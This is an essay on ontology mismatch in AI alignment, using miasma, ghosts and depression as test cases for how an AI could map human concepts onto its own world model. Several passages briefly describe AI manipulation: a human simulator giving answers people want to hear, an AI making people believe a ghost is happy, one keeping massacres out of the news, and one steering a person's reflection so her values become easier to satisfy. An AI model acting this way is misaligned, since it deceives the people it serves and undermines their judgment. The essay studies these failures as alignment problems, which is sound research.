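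South London offered a test because two water companies competed for customers there, in some districts house by house. In 1849 both took their water from the Thames in central London. By 1854 the Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream, beyond the reach of most of the city's sewage, but the Southwark and Vauxhall company had not moved its own. Snow calculated that cholera killed people in Southwark and Vauxhall houses at fourteen times the rate in Lambeth houses during the first four weeks of the 1854 outbreak. The ratio was between eight and nine over the first seven weeks, and five over the next seven.

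Farr's law predicts no difference between two neighbouring houses at the same height. But Eyler explains that Snow compared all of one company's houses with all of the other's, rather than neighbours, because he didn't know how many people each company supplied, or even how many houses it supplied in the mixed districts. A reviewer, E. A. Parkes, objected that the two areas differed in elevation, income and housing. By Farr's own formula, height alone could explain a fourteenfold difference only if one group lived at the high-water mark and the other 166 feet above it, which is hard to believe of companies competing for the same streets. The later, fivefold difference would need only 51 feet, so it was more open to the objection.

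*On the Mode of Communication of Cholera*, the 1855 edition of Snow's book, argues that height mattered only because the water supply differed at different heights. Farr had noticed in 1852 that the areas with the most cholera were both the lowest and the ones whose water came from furthest downstream. He took the dirty water to be one more source of bad air, because it evaporated. The two theories can be drawn like this:

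```
   Farr, 1852                     Snow

   low ground                     low ground
       |                           /      \
       v                          v        v
   foul air                  foul air    sewage in
       |                                 the drinking water
       v                                       |
    cholera                                    v

cholera
```

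Both nets predict the deaths as long as foul air and dirty water occur in the same places. Their predictions differ when someone changes the water but not the air, as the Lambeth company did. Farr took this evidence seriously. He gave Snow unpublished death records and had registrars ask where the victims' water came from. In 1866 a company supplied East London with contaminated water from a reservoir it claimed not to use, and Farr showed that very high mortality was confined to its customers. He then ranked water far above air as a route for the disease. But he kept a version of the elevation law, and never accepted Snow's description of it as a "remarkable coincidence".

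The difference between the nets also mattered for policy. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* (2021) describes how public health experts, notably Edwin Chadwick, believed that the smell of sewage spread cholera. For a period in the 1840s and 1850s, towns banned cesspits and sent their refuse straight into the rivers. This would have been sensible if foul air had been the cause, but in London it put more sewage into the drinking water.

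### Giving the benefit of the doubt

In 1849, "miasma" might have referred to foul air, which existed but didn't cause cholera, or to the bacterium that did. It might also have referred to the sewage that produced both the smell and the outbreaks, or to nothing, since no poison of the kind people described was rising from the Thames.

Putnam's principle of the benefit of the doubt is one way to choose. Speakers often identify a thing by a description that turns out to be slightly wrong. Niels Bohr assumed in 1911 that an electron has an exact position and momentum at every moment, which is false according to later physics. It would be perverse to conclude that his early papers were about nothing. Putnam argues that in such cases we should assume the speaker would have accepted a reasonable correction to his description, and take his word to refer to whatever fits the corrected version.

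Farr's later writing shows what he would have accepted, which we usually have to guess for dead speakers. In the *Report on the mortality of cholera in England, 1848-49*, he proposes the name "cholerine" for the specific matter that causes cholera, and asks whether it travels through water, air, contact or all of these. He was certain that this matter was not alive, but said it could multiply itself. The bacterium multiplies but is alive, and the toxin it releases isn't alive but doesn't multiply, so neither fits the whole description. Farr later used "cholerine" for matter made of tiny particles, and over the years he attributed more and more properties of life to such particles, until they were almost indistinguishable from living organisms. It seems right to say that he had been talking about the bacterium all along.

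The principle gives less reason to think that "miasma" referred to something real. Farr's report on the 1866 epidemic kept air and sewer vapour as minor routes of transmission beside water. He didn't say that miasma was in the water, and if he had, readers would probably have replied that it wasn't miasma, because being in the air was most of what the word conveyed. If charity let us drop that, it could make almost any old belief true, much as Putnam's relabelling did in the Game of Life. Putnam himself limited the principle and didn't extend it to phlogiston.

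### Phlogiston

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned unusually well. The gas was oxygen, but he thought it was ordinary air with its phlogiston removed, so he called it "dephlogisticated air". He also breathed it and reported that his chest felt light for some time afterwards.

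Philip Kitcher argued in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978) that a term like "dephlogisticated air" has no single referent, because what it refers to on a given occasion depends on what led the speaker to use it then. When Priestley explained his theory, the term meant air without phlogiston and referred to nothing. But when he described what he had breathed, it referred to the gas in his apparatus, and he said something true about oxygen. Kitcher calls the set of ways in which a community fixes a term's referent the term's "reference potential".

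Kitcher's proposal suits miasma well. When Farr calculated how much vapour the Thames gave off on summer nights, he was referring to vapour. A doctor who looked at ten sick neighbours and said "there is miasma in this court" may have been referring to whatever had made them ill. On Kitcher's proposal, the doctor's remark could be true.

But it creates a trap for anyone who puts the two uses together:

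1. Miasma caused this outbreak.
2. Miasma is foul air.
3. So foul air caused this outbreak.

Each premise is true on one use of the word, but the conclusion is false. If an AI chose the most charitable referent for each question separately, a resident could ask whether miasma caused the outbreak and whether airing a room removes miasma, get a true "yes" to both, and then open her windows and keep drinking from the contaminated pump.

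### Presences and absences

In *Refining the Causal Theory of Reference for Natural Kind Terms* (2000), Kyle Stanford and Kitcher tried to specify which cause a term names. On their account, someone who introduces a term has in mind a range of samples, a range of foils (cases that may look similar but lack the thing), and the properties that need explaining. The term refers to whatever is part of the full cause of those properties in every sample and is missing from the foils. A single contaminated street would leave many candidate causes, but good foils eliminate most of them.

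In 1854, Snow traced many cholera deaths near Broad Street to its public pump. He also found that a widow and her daughter had died in Hampstead, high above the river and otherwise free of cholera, after drinking water brought to them from that pump.

| Case | Cholera | Foul air | Sewage in the water | Bacterium in the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London riverside, 1847 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
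| Southwark and Vauxhall customers, 1854 | Many deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lambeth customers in the same streets, 1854 | Far fewer | Yes | Little | Little or none |
| The Hampstead widow, 1854 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her neighbours, 1854 | No | No | No | No |

Foul air was present in places without an outbreak and absent in Hampstead, where two people died. Sewage matches the outbreaks better, but it was in the river before the epidemic arrived in 1848. Only the last column, which records the bacterium, matches them fully. If "miasma" referred to whatever produced this pattern, it referred to the bacterium, although nobody could have filled in that column in 1849.

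However, the result depends on which samples the speaker had in mind. Farr's 1852 report also discusses ague, yellow fever and plague as pestilences that are most fatal in low places. Mosquitoes spread ague (mostly malaria) and yellow fever, and fleas spread plague. The causes of these diseases and of cholera have little in common except that they involve microbes, but a microbe also causes smallpox, which everyone agreed that people caught from one another. So if someone used "miasma" for the cause of all the diseases of low places, and counted smallpox as a foil, nothing satisfies Stanford and Kitcher's condition, so her word refers to nothing. If she used it only for the cause of cholera, it refers to the bacterium.

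ARC's party example is easy partly because its miasma causes just one disease. In general, the AI has to learn from the person's model which illnesses she groups together, and then check in the world whether they share a cause. Stanford and Kitcher's account is a causal theory, but it still needs the first step.

### Three ways to reply

Suppose a member of a parish committee in 1849 asks an AI, "Is there miasma in this street?" The drains smell, and the pump water contains the cholera bacterium. The AI can answer using her term, correct the term, or do both.

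| Reply | Question it answers truthfully | What she may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | Is the thing that caused the earlier outbreaks here? | That it is in the air |
| "No, there is no such thing." | Is a poison in the air giving people cholera? | That the street is safe |
| "What caused the earlier outbreaks is here, but it is in the pump water and not in the air." | Both | |

ARC's intuition about the party suggests the plain "yes", and the plain "no" is better science, but in this street one could kill people as easily as the other. A plain "no" is also incomplete for the poisoned guests, who need to know that something else made them ill. The third reply is longer, but she doesn't need to understand bacteria to follow it. Snow stated his theory using only swallowing, water and a "morbid matter" that multiplies, which a committee member could understand.

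But her colleagues might not have believed it, which matters if they label the training data. The official committee that investigated the 1854 epidemic accepted that sewage in the water contributed to cholera, but held that impure air could breed the poison too. Parkes pointed out that in 1832 men had tasted and drunk the discharges of cholera patients without harm. ARC suggests penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better. Under that rule, a reporter that said the poison was in the water might have avoided a penalty, but one that added that it was not in the air would have been less likely to.

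She can avoid part of this problem by asking a question that doesn't contain the disputed word. If the committee is thinking of emptying its cesspits into the river, she can ask how many people will die if it does and how many if it doesn't. Farr and Snow would have agreed on how to count the dead. Farr's law predicts the same number of deaths either way, because the street stays at the same height, but an AI that tracks the bacterium predicts two different numbers.

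## Ghosts: a concept with nothing behind it

The committee member could drop the word "miasma" and ask how many people would die, because deaths were what she cared about. A woman who wants her dead grandmother's ghost to be happy has no such question to ask instead. She believes the ghost lives in her attic and knocks at night when it is unhappy. When she spends an evening there with a heater and burns incense, the house is quiet that night. In fact the knocking comes from a water pipe that contracts in the cold, and the heater keeps the pipe warm. An AI runs the house using a model with variables for the pipe, the heater and the air, and no function of these variables corresponds to a ghost.

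She can ask this AI a question, such as "Is there a ghost in the attic?", or give it a goal, such as "Keep my grandmother happy." The question is easier than the goal.

### "Is there a ghost in the attic?"

The human simulator answers yes because the person it simulates would. An honest reporter should answer no, and both theories of reference allow this for different reasons.

On the latent-variable view, the answer depends on which values her variable for the attic can take. If "no ghost" is one of them, the AI can report it, since it is true of this attic. But if in her model the grandmother is always there and only her mood varies, none of the values is right, and answering "no" rejects the variable instead of reporting its value.

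Externalists have more trouble, because nobody ever learned "ghost" from samples of ghosts. The pipe caused this woman to talk about a ghost, so a crude causal theory would imply that the pipe is the ghost and the answer is yes. As with miasma, one can reply that some parts of the description are too important to give up, such as being a dead person's spirit, which a pipe is not.

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argues that even if archaeologists dug up animals that matched the myth of the unicorn in every detail, this alone would not show that there had been unicorns, because the myth might have no connection with those animals. He also denies that we can say under what circumstances there would have been unicorns. The myth describes the animal's appearance but not its internal structure, so several different species could fit it, and nothing would make one of them the unicorns.

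"Ghost" may just mean "spirit of a dead person that haunts the living". It would then work like "perpetual motion machine", Wentworth's other example of a concept without a referent. Anybody can say what would count as one, so an externalist can say that there are no ghosts because nothing fits the description. If "ghost" works like "unicorn", there are still no ghosts, but the externalist has more to explain. When the meaning of a kind word depends on what it refers to, an empty word seems to have no meaning, and then "there are no ghosts" seems to deny nothing in particular. An externalist can reply that the denial is true because the word's history leads back to stories and never to a ghost. Segal, who thought the man with the sore thigh had his own concept of arthritis, uses empty words to argue against externalism. He says that people who believe in a kind that doesn't exist plainly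 have a concept of it, since the concept helps to explain what they do.

She might next ask about the ghost's mood. Externalists can adopt the convention that a simple sentence about something that doesn't exist is false, or the convention that it is neither true nor false.

| Question | Such sentences are false | Such sentences are neither true nor false |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a ghost in the attic? | No | No |
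| Is the ghost happy? | No | No answer |
| Is the ghost unhappy? | No | No answer |

The first convention is risky for a reporter that answers only yes or no. If it says no to "Is the ghost happy?", the woman will conclude that the ghost is unhappy and burn more incense. A researcher might also penalise the reporter because its probabilities for "happy" and "unhappy" add up to 0 instead of 1, although both answers are honest. It is better for the AI to reply that there is no ghost, whichever of the three questions she asks.

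As with the poisoned guests, a plain "no" is incomplete. She wants an explanation for the knocking, so the AI should tell her about the pipe.

### A goal with a missing input

In *The Pointers Problem*, an agent's utility function takes variables from its own model as inputs, so the woman's utility function can include the ghost's mood. Suppose she gives 5 points to the ghost being content and 10 to her grandson recovering from a bad chest. This evening she can burn incense or take the boy to a doctor.

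In her model, the ghost is content with probability 0.9 if she burns incense and 0.3 if she doesn't. The boy recovers with probability 0.9 if the ghost is content and 0.4 if it isn't, and she thinks the doctor makes no difference. In the AI's model, he recovers with probability 0.95 if he sees the doctor and 0.4 if he spends the evening breathing incense smoke.

| Plan | Boy (her model) | Ghost (her model) | Total | Boy (AI's model) | Ghost (AI's model) |
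|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn incense | 8.5 | 4.5 | 13 | 4 | undefined |
| See the doctor | 5.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 9.5 | undefined |

If the AI uses her model, it burns incense, and the boy gets worse. If it uses its own, it predicts the boy's health correctly but can't calculate the ghost's contribution to her utility, because it has no variable for the ghost. Wentworth calls this a rock and a hard place. Giving the AI a perfect model of the world wouldn't solve the problem, because its designers can't choose the human's model.

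This is why Wentworth calls talk of her values "actually being satisfied" a type error. The vault owner's 99.9% was an estimate of something real, and it was wrong. The woman's 0.9 can't be wrong in that way, because there is no ghost whose mood it could estimate. He compares an AI that tries to learn such a function to one that tries to imitate a text-search program without access to text.

One could instead rely on her estimate and have the AI do whatever makes her believe that the ghost is happy. Wentworth describes an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank them. People give low ranks to worlds where they see mass graves in the news, but don't notice the graves that no reporter found. The AI concludes that they prefer massacres to stay out of the news. We can explain what went wrong because the massacres are real, so people's estimates can differ from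 the truth. We can't explain the failure this way for the ghost, because there is no ghost for her estimate to be wrong about.

### Why the missing input can look harmless

The AI could ignore the undefined column. The doctor then wins by 9.5 to 4, which seems right. This works because Wentworth's agent only needs to know how its total utility differs between plans. He says this is how a person can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about him. If her choices don't affect the stranger, his happiness adds the same amount to every plan's total, so it cancels out when she compares plans. Any fixed number in the ghost's column would cancel out too.

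Several commenters on Wentworth's post doubt that there is a problem. One says he wants ghosts to be happy if they exist, and that he can want this while believing there are none. Another thinks an AI with people's mistaken values would waste some effort on things that don't exist but would do no worse than people do. The second argument is weak, because a capable AI could devote far more effort to incense than the woman could, while the boy got worse.

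A reply to Abram Demski's follow-up post argues more convincingly that most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts. Someone who stops believing in them will still protect her family. But we can safely ignore the ghost's column only if it is separate from her other values. If the woman values honesty because her grandmother's ghost hates lies, the ghost is an input to her judgment of every lie, and we can't subtract its effect.

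### De Blanc's map between models

The earliest proposed repair is for a single agent whose model of the world changes. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent with the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic, its goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. He rejects the simple solution of defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, because the agent might then manipulate the readings.

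He uses simple models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The method searches for a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent then scores a new state by the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns them.

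To judge a candidate φ, de Blanc pairs it with a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction and tests whether each model can simulate the other, a condition that computer scientists call bisimulation. The agent translates a new state into old terms, works out the result of an action in the old model, and translates the result back. It should get about what the new model predicts directly. The search minimises the total mismatch, where D measures how badly the second distribution approximates the first:

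```
sum over actions x of  D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ)   +   D(A₁ ‖ A₀ φ)
                    +
sum over actions x of  D(T₀ˣ ‖ φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹)   +   D(A₀ ‖ A₁ φ⁻¹)
```

His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes to be four squares long. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the best φ was close to this:

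| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about evenly | 3 | 4 |
| Utility, if only the right end counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility, if the old squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The third row is de Blanc's result, which agrees with common sense. The last row applies the same map to a different goal, and the result also looks sensible.

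The ghost is a harder test. Suppose the woman's old model has two states, "ghost content" and "ghost restless". An evening with the heater and incense leads to the first and a quiet night, and an evening without them leads to the second and knocking. The new model's two states, "pipe warm" and "pipe cold", behave in exactly the same way. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models and not on the labels of the states, so φ maps "pipe warm" to "ghost content" with no mismatch. The AI would then count insulating the pipe as keeping her grandmother content.

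Few believers would accept this translation. Yet the pipe fills the ghost's role in her model and caused her to talk about a ghost, so crude versions of the latent-variable view and of externalism would both imply that the translation is correct.

If the pipe instead knocked at random on half of all nights, whatever she did, the new model would need only one state. The best φ would send it to "content" and "restless" with equal probability. Every plan would have a translated utility of 0.5, so the AI would have no reason to prefer one to another. De Blanc's method always returns some map, so we couldn't tell from the result that there was no ghost.

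De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and hopes to start a discussion. He says it is too slow for large models and that it assumes the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. In a short online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature" while so many philosophical problems were open. Another asked why he had chosen that measure of mismatch, which the paper doesn't explain.

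### A translation that can fail

Wentworth wants a translation that reports an error when nothing corresponds to the person's variable, instead of returning the nearest thing. He told Demski that he thinks there is a general way to find correspondences if one allows for such errors. He expects the errors to be rare if natural abstractions work the way he thinks they do.

This requires a test that distinguishes a poor match from no match, and de Blanc's mismatch score is one candidate. The pipe matched the ghost perfectly only because the woman always used the heater and the incense together. If the models also cover evenings when she uses only one, her model predicts that incense brings quiet and the AI's predicts that heat does. No φ can make them agree, so the score gets worse. But the corridor's score is also imperfect, because five squares don't fit exactly into four. The threshold for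 an error would have to accept a corridor of the wrong length and reject a ghost, and nobody has shown that one number can do this in general.

Natural latents, the later version of Wentworth's idea, don't supply the test yet. Their guarantee applies to agents who make the same predictions, but the woman and the AI disagree about incense. The work on natural latents also includes little about empty concepts. The examples in *A Test Suite for Concepts* range from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. "Unicorn", "magic" and "miracle" appear only in a joking dialogue, among the many additions that "Eliezer" proposes.

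An error message may also be too blunt. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* describes a video of a "squirgle", an invented object that exists only in the video. A viewer can still recognise the same squirgle later, predict that a shiny spot will still be there, and discover a scratch on it. Family stories about the grandmother's ghost could be just as consistent. If she likes jasmine in all of them, then "Does she like jasmine?" has a right answer within the stories, and the AI can give it as long as it says that it is talking about the stories.

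One commenter on Wentworth's post would apply the same approach to the goal of making ghosts happy. On this view, the AI should do what would make ghosts happy if they were real, relying in the worst case only on the person's beliefs about how ghosts work. Demski answers that this suits only someone who would keep believing in ghosts against all evidence, and that most people would want to revise their goals if they learned the truth.

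Wentworth says there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors. When the translation fails, the AI learns that the ghost's mood corresponds to nothing, but not what it should do for the woman.

### Demski's believer

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski agrees that Wentworth's original example looks harmless, since nobody has to worry about the happiness of ghosts that don't exist. He then makes the happiness of ancestral ghosts central to a community's morality, so that people use it to explain why they should be honest and diligent and not murder their relatives. He thinks this still isn't a serious problem if people's minds already contain a good way to go on without ghosts, because the AI could work out what that is. So he also supposes that they have no reaction to learning that there are no ghosts that they would trust. They would eventually find something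 to believe, but they can't say now that it would be good.

He lists three ways in which such a person might react:

1. She drops the explanation and keeps the values. Lying is still wrong.
2. She drops every value that she used to explain by ghosts. She still enjoys physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, but truth, family and hard work no longer matter much to her.
3. She keeps what she would have come to value anyway and drops whatever the belief had distorted.

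These three reactions lead to different instructions for an AI. Suppose the woman promised her grandmother never to sell the house, and someone now offers a very good price for it. She would probably refuse after the first reaction and sell after the second. After the third, she would have to ask herself whether she would keep a promise to the dead if the dead could never know.

Demski thinks the choice belongs to her. He wants the AI to learn how people think they ought to deal with losing something they valued, rather than impose a general rule for matching models or treat her first reaction as her true values. People already have experience of such losses. The Alignment Forum's entry *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences to fit a new view of the world.

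He also thinks the AI should start from her beliefs as well as her values. If an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and she doesn't, it can make plans she has no reason to trust, even if it has her utility function exactly right. If she has good reason to trust that AI's model, an AI that starts from her beliefs will come to trust the model too. He means the beliefs she would endorse on reflection, since many of people's actual beliefs are unreliable. In the attic, then, the AI shouldn't simply overrule her about the ghost. It can suggest an evening with the heater and no incense, then one with incense and no heater, so that she can listen each time.

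This approach assumes that reflection leads to conclusions she would endorse and that the AI doesn't steer it. Demski discusses steering at length as a separate problem. An AI whose job is to satisfy her values has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy, and the second reaction would leave less to satisfy. The AI could produce that reaction just by choosing which facts to tell her first.

Her past behavior won't settle the matter either. A reply to Demski's post points out that someone may light incense for the ghosts, to conform to her culture, or because she likes incense. Even if she says it is all for the ghosts, some of the other reasons may be real and matter to her. An AI that took the incense away after showing that there are no ghosts might remove something she would have kept.

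### Kosoy's fixed model

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, argues in a review below *The Pointers Problem* that Wentworth's setup leaves out the fact that people learn. A person has no fixed model of the world, only many hypotheses with different probabilities. The task is then to define a utility function that makes sense in every hypothesis. Kosoy does this by separating a small, permanent model, which gives the utility function its meaning, from the hypotheses, which can be as detailed as they like:

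```
Permanent model:   states S₀
                   reward r(s₀) for each state s₀
                   a range of allowed transitions between states

Each hypothesis:   its own states S and transitions
                   an interpretation map ι from S to S₀

Reward in a hypothesis:   r(ι(s))
```

The map must send the hypothesis's starting state to the permanent model's starting state. The hypothesis's transitions, once translated by ι, must also fall within the range the permanent model allows. The permanent model gives a range instead of exact probabilities so that many possible worlds can fit it. Kosoy borrows the use of ranges from infra-Bayesianism, which she described on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a way to deal with a world too complex for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe.

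Suppose that the woman's permanent model has two states, "content" with a reward of 1 and "restless" with a reward of 0. It allows any probability of "content" from 0.5 upwards after an evening with incense, and from 0.5 downwards after one without. Three hypotheses that fit are:

| Hypothesis | Interpretation map | Expected reward with incense | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ghost likes incense | The ghost's own mood | 0.9 | 0.3 |
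| Only a pipe | "Content" means that incense burned that evening | 1 | 0 |
| Only a pipe, plus a hidden coin toss that affects nothing else | "Content" means heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Evenings with the heater alone could rule out the first hypothesis. The other two predict the same knocking, so no observation can change the odds between them. But burning incense serves her purpose under only one of them, so her initial odds would always decide whether she burns it. Kosoy lists ambiguity between hypotheses that no observation can distinguish as one of the questions the formalism leaves open.

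Both pipe hypotheses are strange because Kosoy's formalism requires every state to map to "content" or "restless", with no way to indicate that neither applies. One could add a third state, "no grandmother", but the permanent model would then need a reward for it. If the model also includes honesty and the promise about the house, it must specify what each is worth when there is no grandmother. Demski's believer doesn't know these values, and although the formalism can represent them, it can't determine them for her.

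Kosoy agrees with Demski that the AI should use the person's prior (her initial probabilities) along with her utility function. But if the person already acts almost optimally by her own prior, the AI seems to have no way to do better. Kosoy's solution is to give the AI different ways to observe and act, including a computer it can program, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses than the person can. Kosoy also mentions infra-Bayesian physicalism, another theory in which utility depends on unobserved variables. She developed it with Alex Appel and explained it in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), but is unsure whether applying it to humans is reasonable.

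The AI in the house can act before any of these theories is settled. It can recommend the doctor, because the boy's recovery was always a separate item in the woman's utility function. It can tell her about the pipe and let her test this with the heater. The incense costs little and does no harm when the boy is out of the house, so there is no hurry to decide whether she should stop burning it. Selling the house would be hard to undo, so the AI should not push her to sell while she is still working out what her promise means.

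## Depression: one name for many linked causes

The insomnia, exhaustion and low mood of depression are real, but they may not have a single underlying cause. Abram Demski uses depression as his main example of ontology mismatch in his follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*. He says that many psychologists regard it as a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, whereas people usually talk as if it were a hidden condition that produces the symptoms. He then imagines that these psychologists are right and that their account is too detailed for a human mind to hold. In this scenario, people still want to get rid of depression, and their AI models every link between the symptoms but has no variable for depression.

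Suppose a doctor asks this AI, "Is my patient depressed?"

### Two models of three symptoms

```
     Common cause                        Network

      depression                 insomnia ------- fatigue
     /    |     \                       \         /
    v     v      v                       \       /
insomnia fatigue poor                      poor
              concentration            concentration
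```

In the common-cause model, depression makes each symptom more likely, and the symptoms don't affect one another. Denny Borsboom and his colleagues at the University of Amsterdam have developed the network model, in which they do. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* gives the example of insomnia that leads to fatigue, which makes it hard to concentrate. Fatigue can also disrupt sleep, so the symptoms may persist after whatever set them off has gone. In the network model, insomnia is part of depression, not an effect of it.

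Demski's remark about psychologists is roughly right. In *Mental Health Professionals’ Attitudes Towards the Network Theory of Mental Disorders*, professionals rated statements from −3 (strong disagreement) to 3 (strong agreement). They rejected the claim that most symptoms have little effect on each other (average −1.7) and were divided over whether most symptoms have the same underlying cause (average −0.1).

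### Why symptom data cannot decide between them

Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*, show that the two models can imply exactly the same probabilities for every combination of symptoms. Their simplest network comes from the physics of magnets and links every symptom equally to every other. For three symptoms that are equally common, it gives each combination a weight:

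```
weight = exp(μs + σs²)

s = number of symptoms present − number absent
```

So s is 3 if all three symptoms are present, −3 if none are, and 1 or −1 if they are mixed. A negative μ makes symptoms rare, and a positive σ makes them tend to agree. Suppose that each symptom present halves the weight (e^2μ = 1/2), and that a combination in which all three agree counts nine times as much as a mixed one (e^8σ = 9). A survey of 990 people would then typically find:

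| Symptoms | People with each combination | Combinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 1 | 720 |
| Exactly one | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Exactly two | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| All three | 90 | 1 | 90 |

The symptoms are strongly correlated. Of the 170 people with insomnia, 110 (65%) also have fatigue, compared with 60 of the 820 without insomnia (7%).

The common-cause model follows from an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac applied to the magnets in the 1960s. It replaces the exponential of a square with an average over a new variable, θ:

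```
exp(a²)  = ∫ exp(2aθ − θ²) / √π  dθ

With a = s√σ, and θ rescaled:

exp(σs²) = ∫ exp(θs) × N(θ)  dθ

N(θ) = bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2σ
```

On the left, squaring s multiplies every symptom by every other, and these products are the links. On the right, θ multiplies s, which is a plain sum, so exp(θs) splits into one factor for each symptom. The symptoms are therefore independent once θ is fixed. The odds of having each one are then ½e^(2θ), which gives a probability of 1/3 when θ is 0 and about 93% when θ is 1.65.

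This is the Rasch model, which examiners use to infer a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers, with severity of depression in place of ability. If the distribution of θ in the population is a particular mixture of four bell curves, one for each possible number of symptoms, the model predicts the same 720, 40, 20 and 90 as the network, and nobody could tell the two apart from a sample of symptoms, however large. Researchers usually assume a single bell curve instead. Marsman and colleagues simulated networks of 20 symptoms in 10,000 people and found that a single bell curve fitted while the links were weak but stopped fitting once σ reached about 0.033.

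Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, add a third explanation, in which the symptoms are independent and only seem related because of how people were selected. Suppose each of the three symptoms independently affects a third of 2,430 people. On average, 720 people will have none, 1,080 will have one, 540 will have two and 90 will have all three. If a survey includes everyone with all three symptoms or none, but only one in nine of the others, it will find 720, 120, 60 and 90, as before. Few surveys would select people in quite this way, but records from clinics always involve some selection.

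We can't count disorders by counting latent variables either. In *Network Psychometrics*, Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016) describe a chain in which the first symptom affects the second and the second affects the third, with no direct link between the first and third. The equivalent latent model has two variables, one that raises all three symptoms together and one that pushes the first and third in opposite directions, but that is no reason to think these patients have two illnesses. The missing link is still evidence against a single common cause, because such a cause would leave every pair of symptoms associated even after controlling for the third.

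A good fit to symptom data therefore doesn't show that "depression" refers to a single thing. VanderWeele (2024) similarly argues that one wave of questionnaire data cannot show how many causally effective factors lie behind the answers. In *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026) review many more equivalences of this kind and warn against confusing statistical models with theories of psychological phenomena.

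The equations also show what θ would be if the network account were true. For a person with given symptoms, θ is 0.55 × s plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.74, so two patients with all three symptoms can have different values of θ. On the common-cause account, this difference is real and might predict which patient will be worse next year, whereas on the network account, the noise was introduced by Kac's identity and corresponds to nothing in either patient.

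Demski describes this ambiguity in general terms. People may adopt a latent variable because it is convenient. A network of 15 symptoms can have 105 links between them, while a single latent variable needs only 15 connections, one to each symptom. But someone who reasons with the variable also believes in an extra fact that could, in principle, vary independently of all the symptoms, and may come to care about that fact. θ would also not qualify as a natural latent, because no single symptom comes close to revealing its value.

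### Treating one symptom

The two models make different predictions about interventions. Suppose a pill cures insomnia and has no other direct effect, and all 990 people take it. On the common-cause model, fatigue stays as common as before. On the network model, everyone eventually becomes like the people who never had insomnia.

| | Before | After (common cause) | After (network) |
|---|---|---|---|
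| Fatigue | 17% | 17% | 7% |
| At least two of the three symptoms | 15% | 11% | 2% |

The nearest thing to this pill is cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, which changes people's sleep habits. *Effectiveness of app-based cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia* reports a randomised trial with 708 young people with insomnia and mild depressive symptoms. Over 12 months, 10% of those who used the app developed major depression, compared with 18% of those who received health education. The hazard ratio was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.87), and about 11 people had to be treated to prevent one case. *Impact of real-world implementation of evidence-based insomnia treatment* reports that Michael Irwin and colleagues found that the same kind of therapy more than halved the likelihood of depression in people over 60 with insomnia.

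*Moderators of Cognitive Behavioral Treatment for Insomnia on Depression and Anxiety Outcomes* describes a trial closer to a direct comparison. Researchers gave 43 patients who had both insomnia and depression online therapy for one or the other. Both therapies reduced the severity of depression equally, and the results held three years later. With so few patients, though, the trial could have missed a sizeable difference.

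Other results are weaker. *Sleep to Reduce Incident Depression Effectively (STRIDE)* mentions an earlier prevention trial that found no difference, probably because few participants became depressed within six months. *From Better Sleep to Improved Mood* reports that depression scores fell by 57% in one study of patients with both conditions, but that the average effect in recent meta-analyses is small to moderate.

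These trials suggest that insomnia does more than indicate depression, but they don't establish the network account. Trouble sleeping is one of the nine symptoms on the standard diagnostic list, and a patient needs five for a diagnosis. Curing it would reduce diagnoses even if every other symptom stayed the same, as the second row of the table shows. A trial would have to report the other symptoms separately to test the two models. Therapy may also improve people's mood directly, which the pill could not do.

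Marsman and colleagues point out another limit. If insomnia makes the hidden condition worse, the common-cause model also predicts that treating insomnia will help with the other symptoms. Studies that follow people over time have a similar problem. Insomnia often appears before depression, but it could help cause depression or be the first symptom of a condition already under way.

### What the word could refer to

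If the network account is right, an externalist can still say that "depression" refers to something. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many kinds, including biological species, are homeostatic property clusters, which are groups of properties that keep occurring together because of some mechanism. No single property is essential, and some cases are borderline. In depression, the links between the symptoms would be the mechanism, and the word would refer to the cluster. According to *Mapping the dynamics of idiographic network models*, network theory takes almost this view, since it defines a mental disorder as a stable state of symptom activation.

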